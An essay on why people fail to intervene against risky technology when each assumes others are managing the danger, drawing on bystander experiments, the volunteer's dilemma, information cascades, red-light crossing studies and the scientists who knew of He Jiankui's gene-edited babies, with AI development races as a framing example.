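# Collective irresponsibility in high-risk technology development: why no one intervenes when everyone assumes others are managing the risk

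## The problem, and the comparison with a crowd crossing on red

Collective irresponsibility in the development of a dangerous technology occurs when many people can see that the technology may do great harm, but each carries on as before, trusting that someone else is managing the risk. This can happen even when nobody involved is reckless or dishonest. Engineers trust the safety team, the safety team trusts the executives, and the executives trust the regulator, so no one may have looked at the danger as a whole.

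The pattern could arise with pathogens, chemicals or reactors. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a striking case because the people who build it have been open about their fears. Katja Grace, who studies the prospects of AI, surveyed more than 550 AI researchers in the summer of 2022. She reported in a 2023 essay for Time that nearly half of them thought high-level machine intelligence would carry at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. On May 30, 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. These three companies are frontier AI developers, organisations that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The term has no exact cutoff. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), an analysis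 of why coordination fails, counts AI laboratories, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities among those developing AI, but only some of these could train a frontier model.

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that helps biologists plan experiments and might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The head of the laboratory intends to release it because an outside evaluator tested it and reported no serious problem. The evaluator had ten days and a list of tests that the laboratory had drawn up. She assumes that the laboratory's staff covered the rest, and that in any case the regulator decides what goes on sale. The official at the regulator has no staff who can test a model, so he relies on the evaluator's report and assumes that an experienced funder would not back a company with this kind of problem. The funder asked about safety and learned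 that there was an evaluator and a regulator. All four are sincere, but each is confident because of the others, and no one has found out whether the model would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

Something similar happens inside companies. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) drew on interviews with product managers who work with generative AI, some of whom linked their inaction on responsible use to a belief that other teams were handling it. These managers mostly worked in larger, more specialised organisations. One, called Peter in the study, described the many teams and the bureaucracy between a product and the market, and concluded, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this." These are people's own accounts of why they did nothing, and they concern everyday misuse more than catastrophe, but they come from people who have more influence than most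 over how AI enters a product.

### The crowd at the crossing

A familiar comparison is with a group of people waiting at a red light. One steps off the kerb, two more follow, and then the whole group moves, each assuming that someone has looked for cars. The person in front may have looked, or may only have noticed a movement beside him and followed it.

There is a Japanese joke about this: *akashingō, minna de watareba kowakunai*, roughly "a red light isn't frightening if we all cross together". People usually credit it to the comedian Takeshi Kitano and date it to about 1980. The psychologist Yokota (2022), in *みんなで渡れば怖くない，はなぜ起こるか？*, gives the wording and traces it to a routine that Two Beat, the duo to which Kitano belonged, performed in the 1980s, so the duo and the decade are on firmer ground than the exact year or Kitano's sole authorship. (Japanese pedestrians do not seem to live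 by the joke. They were half as likely as French ones to follow someone across on red, according to *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*.)

Yokota thinks the joke is about conformity, which he attributes largely to a fear of annoying other people. He describes an experiment in which participants chose one of five pens, four of one colour and one of another. Westerners tended to take the odd pen and East Asians one of the four. When participants were told they were choosing first, so that others would have to take what was left, Westerners took the majority colour about as often as the Japanese did. When told they were choosing last, the Japanese took the odd pen about as often as Westerners did. On this account, someone might cross knowing that the road is not clear, just because it is awkward to be the one left on the kerb.

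Even without that awkwardness, a person in the crowd may be crossing for any of four reasons, and an onlooker could not tell which.

She may think that someone else will look. She knows that somebody has to, and that it is as much her responsibility as anyone's, but nine other people could do it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act when others could act too. If all ten think as she does, nobody looks. Asking one particular person to watch the road would solve the problem.

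Another pedestrian crosses because the others seem calm. He treats their calm as evidence that the road is safe, rather than leaving the job of looking to them. Their calm is good evidence if they have looked, but worthless if they are calm for the same reason he is. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), an AI researcher describes making a similar inference. He had assumed that his colleagues must have good reasons not to worry about human extinction. After ten years in the field, he believed the reasons were mainly cultural and historical: several waves of hype had come to nothing, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would follow if they succeeded. This is one man's recollection, but it shows how long a person can work among experts before finding out why they are calm. A pedestrian who relies on other people's calm needs them to say what they have and have not checked.

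Or he may not look because it isn't his job. The city employs traffic engineers and police officers, and he has done everything anyone asked of him. This reason is common in organisations, where the division of work is deliberate and mostly useful. The sociologist Ulrich Beck used the phrase "organized irresponsibility" to describe institutions that produce hazards for which no one can be held to account. The remedy is to put someone in charge of the whole crossing, with the power to stop people. Peter, the product manager, seems to have had both this reason and the previous one, since he thought that other teams had the task and that their approval meant all was well.

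The last pedestrian may have looked carefully, seen the lorry, and concluded that the other nine will walk out whatever she does. A lookout wouldn't help, because she already knows about the danger. To stay behind, she would need a reason to think that the others will wait if she does, or that having one fewer person in the road is worthwhile in itself. In technology, her reasoning becomes the replacement argument, which holds that refusing to do something is pointless because someone else would do it. Grace reports a stronger version, in which a safer laboratory that pauses may let a more reckless one shape the future.

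It matters which of these is at work, because a remedy for one can leave the others untouched. The May 2023 statement should have helped anyone who had taken industry leaders' silence as reassurance, but it didn't make anyone responsible for managing the risk or give any developer a reason to expect its rivals to stop. Appointing a lookout can even do harm, because it gives everyone else a better excuse for not looking. That is a problem unless the lookout is good, and especially if she had only ten days and someone else's list of tests.

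### Where the comparison fails

A pedestrian can protect herself by staying on the kerb, but a developer who holds back still depends on others' caution if the harm would reach the whole of society. *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical model of a race to build powerful AI, expresses this difference as a number, γ, which is the fraction of their winnings that safe players lose when an unsafe player causes a disaster. This fraction is near 0 at a crossing and near 1 for the dangers that Grace's respondents had in mind.

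Drivers can also brake. Participants in *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* said that they felt safer in a large group because drivers see it more easily, and one described crowds in Paris that keep crossing after the light has changed and block the traffic. The joke is therefore partly true, since crossing with a crowd may be safer than crossing alone. Many technological hazards have no equivalent of a driver who can brake. An escaped pathogen does not spread more slowly because more people are exposed to it, and adding developers to a race will usually make it more dangerous.

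A government that can halt a project or withdraw a product does act somewhat like the driver. But people may keep relying on government oversight after it has ended. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies building powerful AI models to share safety details with the government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that this oversight disappeared when President Trump rescinded the order. A funder who had counted it among the reasons not to worry would have needed to notice that it was gone.

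Everyone at a crossing also knows that the light is red and what red means, whereas people often disagree about whether a new technology is dangerous at all. Slightly more than half of Grace's respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. Some of the people who go ahead with developing a technology have considered the risk and honestly believe that it is safe.

Grace instead compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there if they stepped carefully. But one of them thinks that although the ice may break if he sprints, he can at least sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go for it anyway. One careless runner endangers everybody, including those who have not moved, and there are no drivers to brake for them as there are at a crossing. The runner knows the danger, but he runs because he trusts himself more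 than Bob. If most people think they are more careful than their neighbours, most of them will run.

She offers the thin-ice picture as a correction to talk of an arms race. In a classic arms race one side could get ahead and win, but with AI the winner may be the advanced AI itself, so rushing could be a losing move even for the one who rushes. In her account, whether it is depends on factors such as how much safer it is to go slower, how far one party's precautions protect everyone, whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster, and how the others respond. She also points out that researchers and investors may gain fame and fortune from being first, while for most people it hardly matters which company wins. This is a weakness in her comparison, since on the ice everyone wants the same riches and runs the same risk. People on thin ice also know where they are standing, so the picture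 is of little use for explaining how a danger goes unexamined. The crossing explains that better, but the ice better explains why people who understand the danger still do not stop.

### Raising the alarm and holding back

A pedestrian who looks at the road and calls out a warning provides what economists call a public good. Everyone within earshot benefits, nobody can easily be excluded, and one person's use of the warning leaves no less of it for the rest. Public goods encourage free riding, which means enjoying the benefit and leaving the work to others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* finds the same incentive in AI safety: each actor gains when others invest in it and would prefer to leave the investment to them. A free rider differs from someone whose sense of responsibility has faded, because the free rider knows the work needs doing and has calculated that someone else will do it.

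Public goods differ in how many contributors they need. One person is enough to raise the alarm about a danger, but holding back from building a dangerous system fully succeeds only if every capable developer does it. Suppose ten people act independently. If they are timid and each has only a 20% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If they are conscientious developers and each has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do so is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The assumption of independence is unrealistic, since people in crowds watch each other, and the figure for the alarm also assumes that each person's 20% chance does not shrink as the crowd grows.

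Whether one person is enough to prevent a harm depends on how the harm comes about, not on whether the intervention is an act or a refusal. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses an example from Halpern in which two factories can each pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. Either factory can save the fish by refusing, so one refusal is enough, just as one alarm would be. If one factory's waste were enough to kill the fish, both would have to refuse, and a manager who expected the other factory to pollute could truthfully say that her own refusal would not save them.

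Game theorists study the second kind of river as a weakest-link game, in which the lowest contribution determines the result for everyone. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) explains that the best reply in such a game is to match the lowest contribution among the other players. A developer should therefore hold back if it expects all the others to, but has no reason to do so if it expects even one to go ahead. This is hopeful, because no one in the game wants to go ahead while the others hold back, so all they lack is trust in each other. Real developers may face a worse situation, in which the only one to go ahead wins a large prize. But the harm need not be all-or-nothing, and a developer who stays out might reduce it somewhat even if others continue.

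New actors also affect the two interventions in opposite ways. *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes the number of actors in AI development as large and growing, with none able to coordinate the rest. Each new actor is another who might report a danger, but if they can build the dangerous system, they are also another who would have to agree not to build it.

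## Leaving it to someone else: bystander experiments and the volunteer's dilemma

Even if each person in a group of ten is unlikely to raise the alarm, one of them probably will, provided each is as likely to speak up in company as alone. In the 1960s the social psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané suspected that people are less likely to speak up in company. They started from the murder of Kitty Genovese, who was stabbed to death in New York in 1964. The New York Times reported that 38 people had watched for more than half an hour without helping her or calling the police. Commentators blamed moral decay and the coldness of city life. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) proposed that the number of witnesses itself made each one less likely to help. A lone witness carries all the responsibility for helping, and all the blame if she doesn't. With 37 others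 she shares both, and she may also assume that somebody has already called the police.

The newspaper's story of the 38 witnesses is wrong. Later investigations found no good basis for it, so the case is not evidence that a crowd will stand by while someone dies. Darley and Latané's experiment does not depend on the story, although they took it as fact and textbooks have continued to print it beside their results.

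### The seizure experiment

The participants were psychology students at New York University, most of them women. Each sat alone in a small room and joined an intercom discussion, supposedly about the personal problems of college life. Each student believed the discussion included one, two or five others, but their voices were all recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter had said that he would not be listening.

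One of the voices mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. In his second turn he began to stammer, asked for help, said he was going to die, and choked. His microphone cut out after 125 seconds. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave her room. An assistant was sitting at the end of the corridor.

| Other listeners she believed there were | Students | Reported before the voice cut out | Average time to report |
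|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

All the students who thought they were alone with the victim eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others could hear it. The groups were small (as few as 13 students), but the differences were unlikely to be due to chance.

Many of the students who stayed in their rooms were visibly distressed. Their hands trembled and their palms sweated, and when the experimenter came in they often asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané's impression was that these students were still undecided, torn between the shame of doing nothing and the fear of overreacting or spoiling the experiment, and that the thought of other listeners made doing nothing a little less shameful. Questionnaires on alienation, social responsibility and similar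 traits did not predict who would help. The students also seemed not to know what had influenced them. Those in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but that this had not affected what they did, which is a reason to be cautious about people's later accounts of why they kept quiet.

Darley and Latané calculated the chance that at least one person would help the man having the seizure, using imaginary groups of independent listeners. If each of five listeners has a 31% chance of reporting the seizure before the voice cuts out, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. With a single listener, the chance was 85%. The four extra listeners therefore made help no more likely, and they delayed it. Within 45 seconds, the man had about an even chance of getting help from a single listener and no chance of getting it from a group of five.

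### How far the effect reaches

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 effect sizes from studies going back to the 1960s, with more than 7,700 participants. Overall, the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35), a modest effect. It was weaker when the other bystanders were ordinary participants rather than actors playing a passive part, and when the bystanders were not strangers.

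The bystander effect was also weaker in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer and three colleagues, summarised by the British Psychological Society, participants witnessed a man becoming violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of those who were alone went to help her, but only 6% of those with another person did. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues' explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency sooner and are more shaken by it, and that a companion can be useful in a fight. The meta-analysis claimed that the effect shrinks overall and disappears in certain dangerous situations. Some later writers go further, and *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* describes the meta-analysis as showing that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies at all.

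Laboratory studies mostly test whether one particular person helps, but *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined whether anyone does, using surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. The conflicts ranged from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander did something to calm the conflict or help a victim, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most left it to others even though someone usually stepped in. Later camera studies reviewed in *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* suggest that those who stepped in ran little risk.

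This is consistent with the seizure experiment. As a crowd grows, each person can become less likely to help while the chance that someone helps rises, as long as individual reluctance grows slowly enough. In the New York laboratory, the added reluctance and the added people roughly cancelled out, while on the street the added people had the larger effect. The footage may overstate how readily strangers help, since Philpot and colleagues counted everyone except the two original antagonists, which would have included friends who had come out with them. A street fight is also about as clear as an emergency can be, much clearer than a colleague mentioning over coffee that he is thinking of doing something alarming.

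For unclear and undramatic situations of that sort, Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, offer an explanation that needs no diffusion of responsibility. Their example is a passenger on a crowded bus who wonders whether to offer her seat to someone who may or may not be pregnant. If the offer goes down well she gains some pride, B. If anybody frowns she suffers embarrassment, H. Each person who might react, including the one she means to help, has a chance r of disapproving. With N such people, the chance that at least one disapproves is

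s = 1 − (1 − r)^N

and she makes the offer only if B(1 − s) is larger than Hs. Studies of gambling with money suggest that people feel a loss about twice as keenly as an equal gain. If H is twice B, she will act only while s is below one third. With r at 12%, three possible critics give s = 32% and she stands up. A fourth raises it to 40% and she stays in her seat. People differ in how much they dread embarrassment, so across a population the willingness to help declines gradually rather than stopping at one crowd size.

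In a second version of the model, people also learn from how others reacted to earlier interventions. Those who met with disapproval stop intervening, and those who saw it happen become warier of intervening too, so the bystander effect gets worse.

The evidence for this is still thin. Ng and Clifton gathered 42 studies but did not fit the model to them, because most compared only two or three crowd sizes, and they acknowledge that much of the data would fit diffusion of responsibility equally well. In their favour, the effect also appears when people can take a coupon from a limited supply, where nobody needs help and there is no responsibility to diffuse. The seizure experiment is evidence against their explanation. The students could not see one another, unlike the people in Darley and Latané's experiment where a room filled with smoke. A student who went for help met one assistant in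 the corridor whether she believed one other person was listening or four, so her audience at that moment did not grow with the group. Both mechanisms probably exist, and they need different remedies. Making one person responsible helps against diffusion, while someone who is afraid of looking foolish needs a way to report a mere suspicion without embarrassment.

### The volunteer's dilemma

People can also become less likely to help as a group grows even if they feel neither embarrassment nor a weakened conscience and are only working out what is best for themselves. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed this in 1985 with a game he called the volunteer's dilemma.

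Suppose the electricity fails in a street of N households, and the company will repair it as soon as one of them rings. Every household gains b from the repair, but whoever rings also loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody rings, nobody gains anything.

A household that expected no one else to ring would ring itself, since b − c is better than nothing. If it were sure that a neighbour would ring, it would leave it to the neighbour. The street therefore has N stable arrangements, in each of which one household rings and the rest don't. The game doesn't determine which household rings, but appointing one would. If no one is appointed and the households are all alike, the solution is a probability p of ringing such that, if they all adopt it, none wants to change.

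Ringing brings b − c for certain. Waiting brings b unless all N − 1 neighbours wait too, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(N−1). If ringing were the better choice every household would ring, and then each would wish it had waited. If waiting were better nobody would ring, and each would wish it had. So the two must be equally good:

b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b, and therefore

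p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that nobody rings is (1 − p)^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). If the cost of ringing is a fifth of the benefit (c/b = 0.2), the results are as follows.

| Households | Chance that a given household rings | Chance that nobody rings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 50 | 3% | 19% |

A household with no neighbours would always ring. With two households, there is a small chance that neither rings and the street stays dark. That chance rises towards 20% as more households move in, even though any of them could ring.

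The middle step of the derivation shows why. For any one household, the chance that none of the others will ring is c/b, here 20%, whatever the size of the street. If it were lower, nobody would ring, and if it were higher, everybody would. When a new neighbour arrives, the others therefore become slightly less likely to ring, which offsets the chance that the newcomer will. Each household's expected gain is b − c in a street of any size, the same as if it had rung at once.

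Laboratory tests support only one of the theory's two predictions. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith reported in 2017 that players volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups were less likely than small ones to end up without a volunteer, contrary to the theory. They explained this by allowing for some randomness in people's choices. If 5% of people volunteer regardless of their incentives, for example, a group of fifty will lack a volunteer only about 8% of the time, even if no one else volunteers. The street-camera footage showed a similar pattern. On average, fewer than a quarter of those present stepped in, but someone was more likely to help when more people were around.

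So the volunteer's dilemma explains well why each person holds back, but it underestimates the chance that someone will come forward. It also assumes that everyone knows there is a problem, knows whom to call, and can count on the call to work. In real cases of silence, any of these conditions may be missing.

### The scientists who knew about the gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, planned to use CRISPR, a cheap and easy method of editing DNA, to alter a gene in human embryos so that the children would resist HIV. Women would carry the embryos to term. Any descendants could inherit the change, and scientists broadly agreed that nobody should try this yet. He met the first volunteer couples in June 2017. A woman gave birth to twin girls in October 2018, and the public learned of them in late November, after a reporter came across a description of the project in a Chinese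 clinical trial registry.

Many people outside the project had known much earlier. Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust' behind the world's first gene-edited babies*, reports that He Jiankui's publicist, Ryan Ferrell, later listed about sixty who knew or suspected. They included a Nobel laureate, business executives, at least one Chinese politician and some of the people who had written an American report on human gene editing. The list mixes those who had heard the plan from He Jiankui himself with those who had guessed, and some of them liked the idea. Michael Deem, who had supervised his doctorate, was no bystander at all, since he told reporters in 2018 that he had worked on the project. (According to Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, he has denied through his lawyers a later report that he regularly received data on the research subjects.)

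Stephen Quake, a Stanford bioengineer who had supervised He Jiankui's postdoctoral work, was among the first to hear of the ambition. Quake says he discouraged it and, when that failed, urged his former student to go through the proper ethical and regulatory channels. When he learned of a pregnancy in April 2018, he replied with congratulations and said he hoped the woman would carry to term. A month later, according to MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR baby maker explored starting a business in designer baby tourism* (2019), he introduced He Jiankui by email to a senior colleague as someone with an interesting genome engineering project. Quake describes this as just an introduction, and the colleague's spokesman said the meeting never took place.

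Craig Mello, the Nobel laureate, heard of the pregnancy in the same month. He objected that it put the child's health at risk for no real medical need, and added, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this." Mello then stayed on as an adviser to He Jiankui's company for another eight months, according to emails the Associated Press (2019) obtained through a public records request. Bill Efcavitch, another adviser to the company, told Cohen that he had secretly hoped the experiment would fail.

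Matthew Porteus, a gene-editing researcher at Stanford, learned in February 2018 that a hospital ethics board had approved He Jiankui's experiment. Porteus said in the Associated Press' *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) that he had been angry and had told He Jiankui to talk to his senior colleagues in China. When Porteus heard nothing more, he assumed the project would not go ahead. He also knew that He Jiankui had been talking to William Hurlbut, a Stanford ethicist, and assumed Hurlbut had discouraged him. Hurlbut had spent many hours discussing the subject with He Jiankui and says he challenged him. By the autumn, Hurlbut suspected that He Jiankui had already tried to implant an embryo.

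Most of these people did intervene, in a way. Darley and Latané distinguish direct intervention, such as breaking up a fight, from reporting an emergency to someone better placed to deal with it. Quake, Mello, Porteus and Hurlbut tried to intervene directly, in private, with a man who did not have to listen to them. Greely (2019), in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, names seven scientists and ethicists who had hints or direct knowledge of the work, and writes that none of them disclosed it to anyone in advance.

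### Whose job it was to report

They later gave very different answers. Yu Jun, a prominent Chinese geneticist, sat in the room while He Jiankui took the first couples through their consent forms, though he says he did not know of any plan to implant the embryos. Yu told Cohen that what was going on there was not his business. Hurlbut thought that everyone should admit what they had known and done, and that people had been unsure what to do. Porteus, the most self-critical, told the Associated Press, "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry," and Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *CRISPR's China Crisis* reports that he wished he had alerted other experts. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, called speaking up an ethical responsibility, though not a legal one.

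Only Porteus's account comes close to diffusion of responsibility, and it is not a perfect match. He thought Hurlbut had dealt with the problem by discouraging He Jiankui, which is different from thinking Hurlbut would report it. Still, this is much the same inference Darley and Latané described, in which someone who cannot see what the others are doing supposes that one of them is already taking care of things. The rest did not say they had been counting on anyone, but that proves little, because the students in the seizure experiment did not say so either.

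Other explanations have at least as much support. Scientists routinely hear about each other's unpublished work in confidence, and Greely points out that breaking this convention could slow research down. Porteus defended his silence partly on these grounds, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Recent Human Germline Editing News*. Informing on a colleague also tends to end the relationship, gives the informer a reputation as a snitch, and may lead to a lawsuit. Porteus said he had thought about telling somebody but did not know where to go. He could have spoken to a dean if the researcher had been at his own university, as Greely says, but a professor at Stanford had no obvious way to report a researcher in Shenzhen.

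Kofler (2019) argued in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* that anyone with enough knowledge and concern could have gone to their own dean, the National Institutes of Health or a scientific society, or written a blog post. This is fair but incomplete. None of these bodies had authority over a Chinese hospital, but an alarm can be useful without reaching someone with authority, and a public one would have been hard for the hospital or the university to ignore. However, raising a public alarm means openly accusing a colleague on the basis of private conversations, with some chance of being wrong about his intentions.

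One way to separate these explanations is to ask what each of these men would have done if he had believed that he was the only person who knew. A man who was relying on others would have been more likely to speak, while one stopped by confidentiality or by having nowhere to go would still have kept quiet. Nobody can test this now, but the number of people who stayed silent is suggestive. If each of sixty people had an independent one-in-twenty chance of going public, the chance that none would do so was under 5%. So their individual chances were probably tiny, or they had reasons in common. He Jiankui had also chosen many of them himself. People tend to confide secrets to those who will keep them, so his confidants were much less likely to raise an alarm than sixty passers-by would have been.

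The volunteer's dilemma may not apply to most of them. It assumes that b, the volunteer's own benefit, is larger than c. But the benefit of stopping this experiment would have gone mostly to the children and to the reputation of science, while the burden of reporting would have fallen on the person who reported. For someone who weighed it that way, c was larger than b, and keeping quiet was the better choice no matter how many others knew.

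If so, the remedies worth having change the costs. The presidents of three national academies called for an international mechanism through which scientists could raise concerns, and Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, made the case for one in this field. Greely leans towards a duty to report, perhaps with immunity from lawsuits for those who report in good faith. A place to report and immunity both reduce c. A penalty for keeping silent would also make reporting more likely. If everyone who knew and said nothing faced a penalty d, even when somebody else had reported, c − d would replace c in the formula. With c at a fifth of b and d at a tenth of b, the chance that none of fifty people reports drops from 19% to just under 10%.

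Greely acknowledges that someone would have to decide whether the duty covers plagiarism and small protocol changes as well as dangerous work, and how sure a scientist must be before reporting. Someone would also have to read the reports, many of them from jealous rivals and disgruntled co-workers.

None of these remedies would have much effect on the scientists who could have edited an embryo themselves. As the Associated Press pointed out, CRISPR is so cheap and easy to use that researchers had worried about such an experiment almost from the start. Nearly everyone capable of it held back, but that did not protect the twins from the one man who went ahead. One person willing to report him in 2017 might have been enough to stop him. In Diekmann's formula, a scientist has less reason to raise the alarm when he expects a colleague to do it, so the formula does not fit a weakest-link game,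 in which a developer has more reason to hold back if it expects its rivals to.

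## Reading other people's calm as a sign of safety

Most of the scientists who heard about He Jiankui's plan understood that it was serious. People can also fail to act because nobody around them looks worried, so they never decide that anything is wrong. Latané and Darley studied this in their other well-known 1968 experiment, in which the danger was to the participants themselves.

### The smoke-filled room

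In an experiment described in the psychology textbook of CNM, a community college in New Mexico, students filled in a questionnaire in a small room, some alone and some with two other people. The researchers let in white smoke through a vent until it filled the room, and watched through a one-way mirror.

Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did so when they were with two actors who had been told to ignore it. In five of the eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

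If each student in a group of three were as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would report it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Only three of the eight groups (38%) reported it. We would expect that result if each student had about a 15% chance of reporting the smoke, which is not much higher than the rate for students who sat with actors pretending not to care. Ordinary strangers discouraged each other almost as much as the actors did. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap between 98% and 38% is too large to attribute to chance.

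The students who stayed put later told the researchers that they had not thought the smoke came from a fire. They had taken it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

Psychologists explain this by pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately have a worry and wrongly believe that the others do not. A student notices the smoke and isn't sure what it is. He would feel foolish if he raised the alarm and it turned out to be steam, so he keeps a straight face while he makes up his mind, and glances at the others to see how they are reacting. They are doing the same, so he sees two calm faces. He knows that his own calm is partly a front, but he assumes theirs is real and concludes that they think the smoke is harmless. This makes him genuinely calmer, and when they glance at him, he reassures them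 in turn.

The more often worried people look worried, the more the two calm faces should reassure him. Suppose he first thinks there is a 50% chance of a fire. If he believes that each of the others would show alarm half the time in a real fire, and never otherwise, then seeing two calm faces should lower his estimate to 20%. If people hide their alarm nine times in ten, it should fall only to 45%. He is too easily reassured because he assumes that other people's feelings are easier to see than his own.

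Reading other people's calm as a sign of safety is different from diffusion of responsibility, and the two experiments of 1968 nearly separate them. The students who overheard the seizure were each alone in a room, so no one's calm face could have reassured them. In the smoke-filled room, each student could see that nobody had gone for help, so he had little reason to think someone else was already dealing with it. It would have been more useful for one of the three to say "That looks like smoke to me" than to be put in charge of fire safety, because the person in charge could still have looked at the other two and decided that it was steam.

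Accusing a whole profession of pluralistic ignorance is easier than proving it, because proof requires knowing both what its members privately think and what they suppose their colleagues think. Grace's survey of AI researchers is evidence about their private views, and respondents were so evenly divided that some of the calm in the field was probably sincere.

### Copying choices without seeing the reasons

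A group can also misjudge a risk when nobody is pretending to be calm. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of sensible people who choose in turn, each seeing what earlier people chose. These people can start an information cascade, in which they copy earlier choices and ignore what they observed themselves.

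Suppose many laboratories decide, one after another, whether to adopt a new technique that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each runs a test that gives the right answer two times in three. Each can see whether the earlier laboratories adopted the technique, but not what their tests found. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a laboratory tosses a coin.

Suppose the technique is dangerous. The first laboratory has only its own test to go on, so it adopts the technique if the test wrongly comes out clean, which happens one time in three. The second laboratory can work out the first one's result from whether it adopted the technique. If the second laboratory's own result agrees, it makes the same choice. If the results conflict, they cancel out and it tosses a coin.

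| What the first two laboratories do | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt the technique | 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) | 2/9 |
| Both refuse it | 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) | 5/9 |
| They differ | 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 | 2/9 |

If the first two laboratories have both adopted the technique, the third will adopt it too, even if its own test shows danger. A bad test result is twice as likely when the technique is dangerous as when it is safe. But two adoptions in a row are two and a half times as likely when it is safe as when it is dangerous (5/9 against 2/9), so the adoptions outweigh the test. The fourth laboratory knows that the third would have adopted the technique whatever its test had shown, so it learns nothing from that choice. It is in the same position as the third was, and so is every later laboratory.

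Two refusals lock in refusal in the same way. If the first two differ, their results cancel out and the third starts afresh, as though it were the first. Sooner or later the line settles on one choice or the other, and the chance that it settles on the wrong one is

(2/9) ÷ (2/9 + 5/9) = 2/7, or about 29%.

A laboratory that ignored all the others would be wrong 33% of the time, so a line of any length does only slightly better than one laboratory alone. If 25 laboratories had instead shared their test results and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong about 4% of the time. With 100 laboratories, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

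A long line of adopters is therefore weak evidence of safety. The odds that the technique is safe are 5 to 2 after two laboratories have adopted it, and they are still 5 to 2 after two hundred have. Someone who treated the two hundred adoptions as separate judgements would be far too confident. But a cascade is easy to break. If one laboratory published a bad test result, the odds would fall to 5 to 4, and the next laboratory would rely on its own test again.

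Real laboratories talk to each other, and some would insist on trusting their own tests, so real cascades should be less complete than this one. The model also leaves out any wish to fit in or beat a rival. Still, a cascade forms in the model even though every laboratory is honest and reasons correctly from what it can see, so good faith does not solve the problem. As in the smoke-filled room, participants can see what others do but not the observations behind it. Sharing observations as well as decisions would help in both cases.

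### What pedestrians do at a red light

Both effects are convenient to study at road crossings, because researchers can film people making a slightly dangerous choice in public. Jolyon Faria, Stefan Krause and Jens Krause reported in 2010 that a waiting pedestrian was 1.5 to 2.5 times as likely to cross if the person next to them had started to. People on the same kerb can see the same gap in the traffic, so some would set off together without any copying. But a pedestrian's chance of following also depended on how close they were to the person who went first, which suggests that some pedestrians were copying.

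Pedestrians who followed others into the road took more risk than those who went first. As *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* explains in discussing this work, an oncoming car is much closer by the time the second or third pedestrian steps out than it was when the first one decided to go. People who copy the first pedestrian's decision can therefore be in danger even if it was safe for her. Some followers noticed this halfway across and went back to the pavement.

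A crowd that stands still has the opposite effect. Rosenbloom, in *Crossing at a red light* (2009), observed 1,392 pedestrians at one crossing between 7:30 and 8:30 in the morning. Those who arrived on red were more likely to cross when fewer people were waiting, whether those people were already there or joined them afterwards. Rosenbloom, Shahar and Perlman (2010), in *Compliance of Ultra-Orthodox and Secular Pedestrians with Traffic Lights*, observed 995 pedestrians in two neighbouring Israeli cities and found that each additional person at the kerb multiplied the odds of crossing on red by 0.73. At that rate, four other people waiting would cut the odds to a little over a quarter of those for someone alone.

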